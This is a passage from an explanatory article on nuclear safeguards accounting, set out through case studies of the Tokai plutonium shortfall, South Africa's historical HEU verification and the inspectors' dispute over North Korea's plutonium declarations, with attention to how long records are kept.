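One remedy is to draw up the balance more often, so that less material passes through the plant in each period. Miller found that weekly inventories could reduce the smallest detectable loss at a large plant to about 8 kg. But a full inventory of such a plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate much of the material from instruments while the plant is running. Each extra balance also depends on its own readings and calibrations, so the operator has to keep much more source data.

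### Ten years of small differences

The IAEA's running total of MUF can be a stronger test than a single year's balance. *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, notes that MUF below one significant quantity in each year may add up to more than that over several years.

Suppose nobody notices the miscalibrated input tank at the invented plant, and MUF is exactly 4 kg every year. (In practice it would scatter around 4 kg.) The total MUF grows in proportion to the number of years. If the random errors in different years are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of years. Over ten years, the standard deviation is 3.35 × √10, or about 10.6 kg.

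| Years added together | Total MUF | Standard deviation if yearly errors are independent | MUF in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 kg | 3.35 kg | 1.2 |
| 2 | 8 kg | 4.7 kg | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20 kg | 7.5 kg | 2.7 |
| 7 | 28 kg | 8.9 kg | 3.2 |
| 10 | 40 kg | 10.6 kg | 3.8 |

If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the alarm goes off in the seventh year. Inspectors who add up the figures for the first time after ten years find 40 kg missing. That is 3.8 standard deviations, which random error alone would almost never produce.

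They now need an explanation. The staff recalibrate the input tank and discover the missing 20 litres. The IAEA holds all ten reported balances. But suppose the plant has kept calibration data for only the five years that paragraph 53 requires. For those years, the inspectors can check which table the plant used, recalculate the receipts and explain 20 kg.

The other 20 kg is two and a half significant quantities. Without the calibration data from the first five years, nobody can show that the tank had the same fault then. It may well have, but the staff might have replaced the calibration table in year five, in which case someone could have removed 4 kg a year until then.

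Once the inspectors correct the last five years, the ten-year total falls to 20 kg, or 1.9 standard deviations, and the alarm disappears. They may then stop investigating, even though the first five years are no easier to explain.

All of this assumes the random errors are independent between years. Plants often use the same tank, scales and reference samples for a long time, so an error in any of these repeats from year to year. If the whole 3.35 kg were a repeating error, the ten-year standard deviation would be 33.5 kg, the 40 kg would be only 1.2 standard deviations, and adding up more years would never produce an alarm. If half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from repeating errors and half from independent ones, 40 kg would be about 1.6 standard deviations.

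The operator normally estimates how large the measurement errors are and how much of the error repeats from one measurement to the next. An operator who wanted to hide a slow removal of material could exaggerate the repeating part. Old calibration data can show whether the estimate is reasonable. For example, six calibrations of a tank over ten years show how far its readings drifted. A plant that has discarded the first few calibrations has lost part of that history, even if it made no false entries.

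### The shortfall at Tokai

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant began operating in 1977. On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant's plutonium was 206 kg short over its lifetime, and denied that anyone could have illicitly removed any of it, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the shortfall as enough for 25 nuclear bombs, or about 8 kg per bomb.

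On 1 April the government revised the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error. The ministry's own account was more complicated. It appears in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's material accounting. (MEXT is Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology.)

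The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. The power stations had calculated how much plutonium their reactors produced. The Tokai plant made the first measurement, in its input tank, after dissolving the fuel. Between 1977 and September 2002, the power stations' calculations exceeded the plant's measurements by a total of 206 kg, about 3% of the plutonium in the fuel. The difference arose before the plant separated the plutonium from the fuel.

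Such a difference can come from a poor calculation or be the first sign that material is going somewhere else. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken feed pipe to one of the measuring tanks leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several of the safety detectors were not working. Kuperman and colleagues report that the first indication came in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, when the company's safeguards staff noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference.

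At Tokai, a working group of the Japanese government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced 147 kg of the difference to three causes:

| Where the plutonium went | Amount | How the working group arrived at the figure |
|---|---|---|
| It decayed in storage before the plant measured it | 29 kg | A calculation for fuel from before 1994 |
| It stuck to the fuel's metal tubes, which the plant discarded | 12 kg | A new instrument that detects neutrons from the tubes |
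| It reached the liquid waste tanks without passing through the input tank | 106 kg | Improved analysis of the waste, and a new estimate for waste already turned into glass |

The plant chopped up the fuel and dissolved it in acid, and some undissolved solids collected on a filter ahead of the input tank. When the staff washed the filter, the washings carried plutonium straight to the waste tanks. The plant never recorded that plutonium in the ledger as a measured receipt.

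The correction therefore had to change the old figures for receipts as well as waste. If Japan had corrected only the waste figure, the plant would have appeared to have discarded 106 kg that it had never received, and MUF would have fallen by the same amount. A false explanation for one number tends to create a discrepancy in another, if the other records still exist.

### What made the revision possible

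The calculation for the 29 kg relied most heavily on old data. Spent fuel contains plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. A kilogram of plutonium that is 12% plutonium-241 loses about 16 g this way in three years of storage. From 1994 the accounts allowed for this loss, but nobody had calculated it for earlier fuel. To do that, the working group needed to know how much plutonium-241 each delivery contained, when the power station had shipped it and when the plant had measured it. MEXT does not list the records it used. Any that dated from the original deliveries would have been between 9 and 26 years old in 2003, so a plant that kept its records for only five years could have destroyed all of them.

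The 106 kg estimate relied more on measuring the waste than on paperwork. The liquid was still in the tanks, and improved analysis showed it contained 94 kg of plutonium. The plant had already sent some waste to be turned into glass, and the working group estimated that this waste contained another 17 kg. After rounding, the total was 110 kg. About 4 kg had passed through the input tank in the normal way, which left 106 kg that had bypassed it. Glass is much harder to sample than liquid, so the 17 kg estimate probably came from records of how much waste the plant had transferred and what was in it.

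MEXT gives less detail about the 12 kg. The plant's operator developed the neutron instrument with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which explains why this figure was not available earlier. If the staff measured only some of the discarded tubes, they would have needed old processing records to extend the result to the rest.

The remaining 59 kg is harder to investigate. The ministry attributed it to errors in measurement and in the reactor calculations. The original fuel no longer exists, so nobody can measure it again. Rerunning the calculations with a better computer code would require the reactors' operating histories, some of them from the 1970s. Those records belonged to the power companies, not to the Tokai plant.

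The case also took a long time to settle. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), the IAEA had inspected Tokai since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the old liquid waste only in 1996. It gave Japan the results in 1998, and they differed from the operator's declarations. UN News also reports that the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator studied the problem while the plant was shut down from 1997 to 2000, and improved how the operator prepared and analysed its samples. The public announcement came two years after that.

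The comparison of inspectors' and operators' measurements worked about two decades after the plant opened because the plutonium was still in a tank. If the operator had turned all the liquid into glass before 1996, the inspectors would have had to rely much more on the operator's incorrect figures.

### Was 59 kg a normal error?

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in January 2003 that the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted nuclear material from Tokai. MEXT reported in April that the IAEA had confirmed the corrected values. The 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium the plant had processed, and MEXT judged this reasonable given the errors involved.

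Japan's Atomic Energy Commission discussed the revision that day, according to its draft minutes, *第９回原子力委員会定例会議議事録（案）* (2003). The head of the ministry's safeguards office told the commissioners that the IAEA did not regard 59 kg as particularly abnormal. One commissioner asked whether the plant's staff had known about the problem before the IAEA raised it. The official thought they had known there would be a difference, but could not say they had expected such a large one. The chairman doubted that the power stations and the plant had communicated well, and said that without good communication nobody could use the plant's measurements to test the reactor calculations.

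Whether 59 kg is normal depends on how far errors are assumed to repeat from year to year. The plant extracted about 6.9 tonnes of plutonium in 25 years, or about 276 kg a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly shipper/receiver difference had a standard deviation of 1% of that year's plutonium. If the errors were independent from year to year, the standard deviation over 25 years would be about 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four times as large. If the same error affected every year, the standard deviation would be 69 kg, and 59 kg would be unremarkable.

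The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because a computer code that overestimates plutonium one year will probably do so the next. The IAEA's conclusion is therefore plausible. But if someone had removed a little over 2 kg every year, the loss would also have fallen within the same allowance for error, so the accounts alone could not have ruled out diversion.

MEXT cites seals, surveillance, inspections, checks of the plant's design and complementary access under the Additional Protocol, in addition to the accounts, as grounds for the IAEA's finding of no diversion. The IAEA handbook describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements, but at Tokai the finding had to depend heavily on the complementary measures.

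Lyman questioned how Japan could have derived such precise corrections, since the plutonium in discarded tubes and liquid waste is hard to measure and the original composition of the fuel was uncertain. Kuperman and colleagues repeated the objection in 2014. MEXT's report explains the methods, which partly answers the objection, but it gives no margin of error for the 12, 29 or 106 kg. An error of 10% in the 106 kg alone would be more than a significant quantity. The 59 kg is less exact than it looks because it comes from subtracting three uncertain figures from a fourth.

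He also complained more broadly that the IAEA was reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations and so let them stay open for years or even decades. The ministry conceded the delay at Tokai, saying it ought to reflect on how long the correction had taken and would try to respond faster in future.

### Recovering the material

A second discrepancy at the Tokai site shows what inspectors can do when records and instruments are not enough. A plant there made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, the staff noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the *gloveboxes*, the sealed enclosures in which they handled it. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg on 69 kg. The IAEA therefore could not exclude the diversion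 of a significant quantity, even if the measurements accounted for all the missing plutonium.

The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and recover the powder. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, though not below 8 kg. More complete records would have made little difference, because the staff had never been able to measure the powder accurately.

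Old records were part of the problem at a similar fuel plant in Cadarache, France. In 2002 Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own safeguards inspections, reported an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for there. Kuperman and colleagues report two explanations: the inspectors and the operator had used different measurement techniques, and the historical accounting records defined some materials poorly. Resolving the matter took at least two years. A record kept beyond its retention period can therefore still be of little use if it doesn't identify the material precisely.

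When the Cadarache plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. In 2009, two weeks into the clean-up, the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that workers had collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The measurements and models behind the 8 kg estimate might have shown whether other estimates made in the same way needed correcting.

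## South Africa: checking a past programme from its production records

IAEA inspectors had visited the Tokai plant since it opened, so they could compare the operator's measurements with their own. In South Africa they had no such measurements, because the enrichment plant they needed to check had run for about 15 years without international inspection and had closed before they arrived.

### From enrichment to disclosure

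The Pilot Enrichment Plant stood beside the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria. It enriched uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride mixed with hydrogen, in a long series of stages called a cascade. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), described the plant's history. The first stages started up at the end of 1974 and the full cascade in March 1977. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium (HEU) in January 1978. In August 1979 a reaction between the two gases stopped the plant, and it did not produce HEU again until July 1981. In the second half of 1986 it made low enriched uranium for a power station, then went back to HEU and closed in February 1990.

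Some of the HEU fuelled a research reactor called SAFARI, but about half went to a secret weapons programme. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six nuclear devices and made the HEU core of a seventh when the government ended production in November 1989. ARMSCOR, the state arms company, took the devices apart, melted down the HEU and returned it to the AEC by 6 September 1991. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 16 September.

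South Africa's initial report, submitted on 30 October, listed the HEU but did not mention weapons. Stumpf argued that South Africa had no duty to mention them, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins and the programme had already ended. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, also thought there was no such duty, but noted that inspectors soon became suspicious. One reason was the amount of HEU. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation among former inspectors, Demetrius Perricos said that nobody would make so much just to fuel the SAFARI reactor. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, 18 months after the agreement took effect.

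By then the IAEA had spent more than a year checking whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material. Its General Conference, the annual meeting of member states, had requested the check in September 1991. To do this, the inspectors had to work out how much HEU the pilot plant had ever made.

### The uranium-235 balance

An enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235. It divides the uranium it receives, the feed, into a product with more uranium-235 and *tails*, or depleted uranium, with less. Over the life of the plant:

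uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in products + uranium-235 in tails + losses and material left in the plant

A tonne of natural uranium contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235. If a tonne of tails contains 4.56 kg, about 2.55 kg must have gone into the product. Inspectors can multiply that difference by the tonnes of tails and compare the result with the product the state has declared.

The method works badly if nobody has measured the tails well. Stumpf acknowledged that South Africa's tails cylinders, which numbered more than 270, held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Depleted uranium was worth little, so the AEC had not mixed the contents of each cylinder or analysed them accurately. Thomas Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put the number of cylinders at about 600 and added that the plant had filled them in layers. The uranium-235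 content of the tails varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years, so a sample from one layer could differ from the cylinder's average.

The AEC estimated the average at 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Cochran also had a figure for the total weight of the tails, 370,643 kg. Those numbers give:

| Quantity | Calculation | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the tails | 370,643 kg × 0.456% | 1,690 kg |
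| Separated into products | 370,643 kg × (0.711% − 0.456%) | 945 kg |
| Standard deviation of both | 370,643 kg × 0.071% | 263 kg |

The second line leaves out the feed that became product, which would add a little. Two standard deviations come to 526 kg, the uncertainty the AEC had made public. Cochran subtracted the tails produced during start-up periods and while making reactor fuel. He estimated that the remaining HEU should contain about 758 kg of uranium-235, give or take 526 kg.

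The IAEA's inspectors calculated the same kind of balance from the plant's accounts. In the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they reported an "apparent discrepancy" and suggested that poor measurement of the tails might explain it. Neither of the IAEA's two public reports gives the size of the discrepancy, its uncertainty or the weight of the HEU. Cochran reported that South African officials held that publishing the amount of HEU would harm non-proliferation because all of it was in one place. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reported that the enrichment level of the remaining stock was still classified.

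Cochran had to infer the size of the discrepancy from the AEC's remark that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times as large. The discrepancy was therefore less than 105 kg of uranium-235. He reasoned that it was probably more than 88 kg, since otherwise the AEC would have said "six times". He assumed the declared HEU was less than the calculated amount, so the difference could be hidden material, enough for about two of South Africa's weapons.

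Even 105 kg is only 0.4 standard deviations, far too little to trigger an alarm. An alarm at three standard deviations would have required a shortfall of 789 kg, more than all the uranium-235 in the HEU the plant is now thought to have made. South Africa could have hidden its entire arsenal without failing this test, so the inspectors needed other evidence.

### Fifteen years of daily records

South Africa first offered the operating records of the closed plant. The inspectors thought this was not enough, and the AEC agreed to add the plant's accounting records, the records of a larger enrichment plant, and the history of all its nuclear material, including imports. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s. For the pilot plant, the inspectors used:

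| Record | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| Feed and product registers | How much uranium entered the plant and how much product left |
| Availability of the plant, its cascade and its stages | When the plant could have been enriching uranium, and how much of it was working |
| Operating parameters | How much enrichment those stages could have achieved |
| Electricity consumption | Whether the plant was really idle during declared shutdowns |
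| Transfers between facilities | Whether the HEU that left the plant arrived where it was supposed to go |

The team had too many records to read in full, so it made random consistency checks and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. It found that the records agreed with each other and with the declared production. But the electricity data began only in 1980, so the team could not use them to check the HEU made between January 1978 and August 1979.

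The AEC also handed over its own figures for material unaccounted for (MUF) in each year of operation. The inspectors left these figures out of the evaluation because they were too uncertain. The plant's managers had lacked instruments for measuring the uranium held up in the equipment, and had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain it.

Over the following year, members of the team made four more visits to South Africa and went back over particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC staff. The AEC supplied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and building materials. Uranium that has reacted inside the plant is in neither the product nor the tails, so a simple balance would show it as missing product. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that these clarifications had substantially reduced the discrepancy and that it was "reasonable to conclude"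 that the products and tails were consistent with the feed.

The IAEA did not publish how much each clarification contributed to the improvement. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the improvement to counting weapons-programme HEU that South Africa had not previously reported. That is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's finding that this HEU was back with the AEC and under safeguards when the agreement began.

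Cochran's estimate suggests how useful the daily records were. A cascade produces tails for some time before it yields any HEU, and Cochran did not know how long this period lasted. He assumed seven months for each of the plant's two start-ups, which gave about 37,000 ± 16,000 kg of tails with no matching product. At 2.55 g per kilogram, that 16,000 kg margin alone makes the result uncertain by about 41 kg of uranium-235, or more than one significant quantity. Inspectors with the feed and product registers could look up when each period began and ended.

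The IAEA also used the operating records for a second test, estimating how much HEU the plant could have produced, and found that this capacity was consistent with the declared amount. The balance and the capacity test guard against different deceptions. If someone had removed a cylinder of HEU and deleted it from the product register, the records would still have shown the feed and tails, and a sufficiently precise balance would have revealed a shortfall. The balance would not have revealed a whole production run that was omitted from the records along with its feed and tails, but the cascade would have had to run at a time when the operating records showed it idle or doing something else.

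All of this assumes the records were genuine. South Africa would not let the inspectors remove the archive, but it gave them copies of several thousand records and some of the originals. Perricos recalled that the IAEA sent samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which independently dated the paper and ink and got the same results. Another inspector, who had recalculated 15 years of operations with hand calculators, said he had never doubted the records because he came to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them.

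In 1978 the plant's staff had little reason to falsify records, because nobody expected inspectors and false entries would have confused the AEC's own managers. Records made before a state considers joining a treaty may therefore be more trustworthy than later ones, although old ink does not prove that an entry was true.

### What South Africa destroyed or never wrote down

On 17 March 1993, a week before his announcement, de Klerk ordered staff to destroy the documents on the weapons programme, and they finished on 23 March. The inspectors had production records for the HEU, but much less evidence of what ARMSCOR had designed with it.

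The loss did little harm to the HEU accounting. The dismantling records were still detailed enough for inspectors to match ARMSCOR's figures for the HEU parts with the AEC's ledgers. They audited the transfers in both directions and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had been returned. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the programme received about 478 kg and lost about 6 kg of it, so the inspectors' conclusion has to allow for some processing losses.

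The history of the weapons rested on weaker evidence. The inspectors interviewed staff and compared the serial numbers of surviving parts with log books that recorded how ARMSCOR had built each device. No one had kept a record of dismantling the demonstration device or the early experimental ones. The IAEA concluded that its findings were consistent with the declared scope of the programme. Without the full design archive, however, the agency was less likely to discover whether South Africa had got further with advanced weapons than it admitted.

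The IAEA did not want the rest of that archive to survive either, since it could have helped someone else build a bomb. The team recommended keeping the remaining records for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroying them. Perricos described trucks carrying the papers into the desert to be burned. His own notes went into the director general's safe in Vienna, and he no longer knew what had happened to them. Anyone repeating that part of the investigation would have very little to work from.

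South Africa had no records of how much natural and depleted uranium it had sent to the weapons programme. Its officials explained that they had regarded the uranium as ordinary metal. The IAEA therefore reached a weaker conclusion, that there was "no indication to suggest that substantial amounts" were unaccounted for.

The AEC withheld one other set of documents, the shipping papers for uranium it had imported outside safeguards, to protect its suppliers. This left a possible gap in the balance, since undeclared feed could have been enriched into undeclared HEU. The inspectors analysed samples and found no evidence that imported low enriched uranium had been fed into the enrichment plants.

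The AEC balanced its accounts alongside its financial audits, so the quality of its records largely depended on the price of the material. It measured HEU carefully, tails poorly and the weapons programme's natural uranium not at all. The tails would have mattered much more to an inspector than they did to an accountant.

### Records that nobody had to keep

The pilot plant was outside safeguards throughout its working life, so no agreement required the AEC to keep its records. The IAEA noted in 1992 that comprehensive agreements require records to be kept for only five years, and that the older records "fortunately, had not been destroyed". Perricos said the inspectors could assess completeness only because these records had survived. He joked that South Africa "hadn't followed the rules" because it had kept records for more than five years, which no rule prohibited.

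Suppose the five-year rule had applied, and the AEC had destroyed every record as soon as it was five years old. When the agreement took effect in September 1991, the oldest surviving record would have dated from September 1986. By Cochran's chronology, the plant made HEU for about 115 months, 78 of them before that date. The inspectors would have had no daily records for about two thirds of the time the plant was making HEU.

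The inspectors also depended on South Africa's willingness to show them what had survived. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos wrote in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (1995) that the team needed extensive cooperation to enter closed facilities and consult historical operating records. Stumpf thought an ordinary comprehensive agreement could not easily deal with so much history. The IAEA could have asked for special inspections, but he believed these quickly became confrontational, as they had in North Korea, where inspectors disputed the initial report. South Africa instead invited the IAEA to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

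For the first 18 months this openness did not extend to the weapons. In 1992 the inspectors asked to see the Vastrap site in the Kalahari desert. They found a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. No test had taken place, but South Africa had drilled two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s. Stumpf later said that a corrugated iron shed was built over one of the shafts in 1987. This was probably the building the inspectors saw. The inspectors had accurate records of how much HEU South Africa had made while South Africa was still misleading them about what it was for.

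### Doubts about completeness

Cochran objected mainly that the tails were still badly measured. The AEC maintained that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails and that better measurements would show this. Cochran replied that a more accurate figure could just as easily make the discrepancy larger, and he urged the IAEA or the United States to measure the tails again.

The IAEA supported its case with other checks besides the balance. Its inspectors had analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium, checked the plant's capacity, traced the HEU through the conversion and fuel plants, and visited every location they asked to see. By September 1993 they had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites. To hide a substantial amount of HEU, South Africa would have needed to falsify several kinds of record consistently over many years.

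This is good evidence that South Africa did not hide a large part of its production, but weaker evidence that it did not hide one or two bombs' worth. The AEC supplied nearly all the records, as well as the technical data behind the capacity estimate, so the tests were not fully independent. The IAEA acknowledged "inherent difficulties" in evaluating 15 years of historical data, and it did not publish a margin of error that would let outsiders judge how small a loss it could have detected.

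According to Albright, South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg of HEU. He now puts the total at about 993 kg, containing 677 kg of uranium-235. The additional 72 kg or so was recovered, identified or measured after the plant closed, and most of it was probably in scrap, filters and powders. If it had the 42% enrichment typical of such leftovers, it contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, a little more than one significant quantity. There is no sign that anyone had hidden it. But the IAEA had reported in 1992 that it found no evidence of an incomplete inventory, and that finding did not rule out an omission of this size.

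Even the 993 kg figure leaves out some HEU that was later found in waste. Thousands of drums of waste stood on a hill at Pelindaba, and measuring them took years. Perricos recalled that random sampling was hard because the chosen drum might be in the last row, with cobras and pythons in between. Albright considers the resulting changes to the total relatively small.

The larger enrichment plant, which made only low enriched uranium, had also shown a discrepancy. The IAEA had given it lower priority and was still working on it when the 1993 report appeared. Two decades later, Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* described the case as a continuing debate between analysts who trusted South Africa's officials and others who still worried about the accounts. South Africa had meanwhile adopted an Additional Protocol in 2002, which gave the IAEA wider access. According to the Belfer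 Center, the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

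## North Korea: when records and physical evidence disagree

When inspectors started work in North Korea in May 1992, they had good samples but very few records, whereas in South Africa they had a large archive but poor measurements of the material.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. By then the country had operated a reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, for roughly six years without inspection. The reactor had a nominal output of 5 megawatts of electricity and a graphite core with 812 channels for short rods of natural uranium. Reactors of this type are well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

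### One declared campaign

North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992, declaring less than 100 g of separated plutonium. It said a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory had dissolved a few damaged fuel rods and extracted the plutonium in a single *campaign*, or production run, in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) gives the declared figures as about 130 g of plutonium in the rods, of which the plant recovered 90 g and lost 40 g. Albright calculated that 130 g corresponds to about 70 of the roughly 7,700 rods in the core.

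The declared 90 g was about 1% of a significant quantity, which was reassuring only if nearly all of the first core was still in the reactor, as North Korea insisted. Inspectors could have tested that claim against operating records. The reactor's log would have shown when it had shut down and for how long, fuel-handling records would have shown which rods had come out, and the Radiochemical Laboratory's records would have shown how much fuel it had dissolved.

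The IAEA asked for operating records that summer, but Albright writes that North Korea provided few. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea gave some further information during later inspections, but no satisfactory explanations or "adequate documentary evidence".

### Two tests of the samples

The inspectors had taken samples of the separated plutonium and the waste. They had also wiped surfaces inside and near the gloveboxes where staff handled freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States tested the samples in two ways.

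The first test compared isotopes. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 indicates the fuel's *burn-up*, the energy it has released per tonne. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements but does not separate its isotopes, so the traces of plutonium in the waste from a reprocessing campaign should have the same isotopic mix as the plutonium it produced.

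The plutonium in the product did not match the plutonium in the waste. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024) reports that the plutonium in the product contained 2.4% plutonium-240 and the plutonium in the waste about 2.25%. If half of the plutonium in the waste had come from the declared rods, the other half would have contained about 2.1% plutonium-240. The residues in the gloveboxes did not match the product either.

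This test is not conclusive, because rods from different parts of a core have different burn-ups. A plant that dissolved them in turn without mixing the solutions could produce a mismatch within one campaign.

The second test dated the plutonium from the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241, which had also explained part of the shortfall at Tokai. Purification removes the americium that has built up, and new americium then accumulates at a known rate. If a sample contains *x* grams of americium-241 and *y* grams of plutonium-241, the time since purification is

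*t* = −(1/λ) × ln(*y* / (*x* + *y*))

where λ is the decay constant of plutonium-241, about 0.0485 per year for a half-life of 14.3 years. (Albright, who gives the formula, used a half-life of 13.2 years, which makes every age about 8% shorter.) For a sample analysed in mid-1992, the formula gives:

| Date of purification | Americium-241 as a share of americium-241 and plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 4.7% |
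| Mid-1990 | 9.2% |
| Mid-1989 | 13.5% |

The IAEA's results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

The analysts had to avoid mixing material from different campaigns, because an equal mixture of plutonium from 1989 and 1991 would contain 9.1% americium by this measure and look almost exactly like plutonium from 1990. They could keep the material separate because the technique, which the IAEA had adopted from its work in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, could analyse particles containing a few millionths of a billionth of a gram of plutonium.

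Another objection is that cleaning could have distorted the dates, but this seems weak. The plant's operators had washed the insides of the gloveboxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other. However, the IAEA found the same kind of inconsistency in samples from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents.

A larger limitation is that the americium test dates the plutonium but does not measure its quantity. A campaign that produced 10 g would leave the same ratio as one that produced 10 kg. In January 1993 the IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

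### Explanations without records

North Korea gave an innocent explanation for the mismatch between product and waste. It said that in 1975 its scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor, and that this old waste had mixed with the new. It also said that the IAEA had misjudged the fuel's burn-up, because the control rods had suppressed the reaction on one side of the core in the early years.

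Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account could explain a few of the inconsistencies. But waste from 1975 does not explain the glovebox measurements, and uneven burn-up does not affect the americium dates. A log of control rod positions could have supported the claim about uneven burn-up, but North Korea did not provide one.

The inspectors considered two possible sources for the extra plutonium. If it came from the research reactor, it would amount to a few tens of grams at most, but if it came from the 5-megawatt reactor, it could be several kilograms.

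The second possibility depended largely on a shutdown in 1989. US Defense Secretary Les Aspin said it lasted 100 days, though another US official later said it was closer to 70. Albright estimated that the shutdown was long enough to remove between half and all of the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The plutonium samples suggested a burn-up of about 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, at which each tonne contains 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. The removed fuel would then have held 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, and recovering 90% of it would have yielded 6 to 13 kg.

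The estimates therefore ranged from 90 g to 13 kg. The reactor and fuel-handling logs for a few months of 1989, if genuine, could have settled most of the difference.

### The request for special inspections

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked North Korea for a special inspection. He wanted historical records, including waste records, and access to two sites where the IAEA believed North Korea was storing waste.

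Inspectors had visited one of the sites the previous September and seen what looked like a one-storey military building. US satellite photographs later showed that two storeys had been visible before someone piled earth around the lower one. They also showed trenches, possibly for pipes, between the building and the Radiochemical Laboratory. At the other site, earth and landscaping covered a structure that resembled the waste stores the Soviet Union supplied with its research reactors. The IAEA could have learned much more about how much plutonium North Korea had separated if it had found waste from an undeclared campaign.

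North Korea replied that these were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the IAEA's reliance on intelligence from the United States, which it accused of fabricating the evidence. On 25 February, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that access was "essential and urgent". In their history of the Additional Protocol's negotiation, Rosenthal and colleagues describe this as the first time the Board had used its power to demand a special inspection without delay. The only earlier special inspection was in Romania, at the government's request.

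On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, days before it would have taken effect.

The Board found that North Korea had refused to cooperate and give access, and that the IAEA therefore could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted. It did not find that diversion had occurred. The non-compliance finding also did not cite the article on keeping records, which would have been a weak basis for a complaint because the disputed campaigns predated the agreement. The IAEA's stronger argument was that North Korea had to provide enough information for inspectors to check its initial report, regardless of how old the records were.

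### Unloading the core

The fuel in the reactor could still show whether North Korea had told the truth. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have about eight years of burn-up, while replacements loaded in 1989 would have about five.

But fuel near the centre of a core can burn several times as fast as fuel near the edge, so inspectors also needed to know where each rod had been. For example, a rod with a burn-up of 400 megawatt-days per tonne could have spent eight years in a position where fuel gains 50 a year, or five years where it gains 80. The IAEA therefore wanted to select a few hundred rods from specific positions as they came out of the core.

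North Korea shut down the reactor in April 1994. On 12 May it told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the fuel without the safeguards measures the agency had requested. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but not select rods. North Korea had said the work would take two months, but the operators used a second unloading machine and worked around the clock, removing almost half of the fuel by 27 May and nearly all of it by mid-June.

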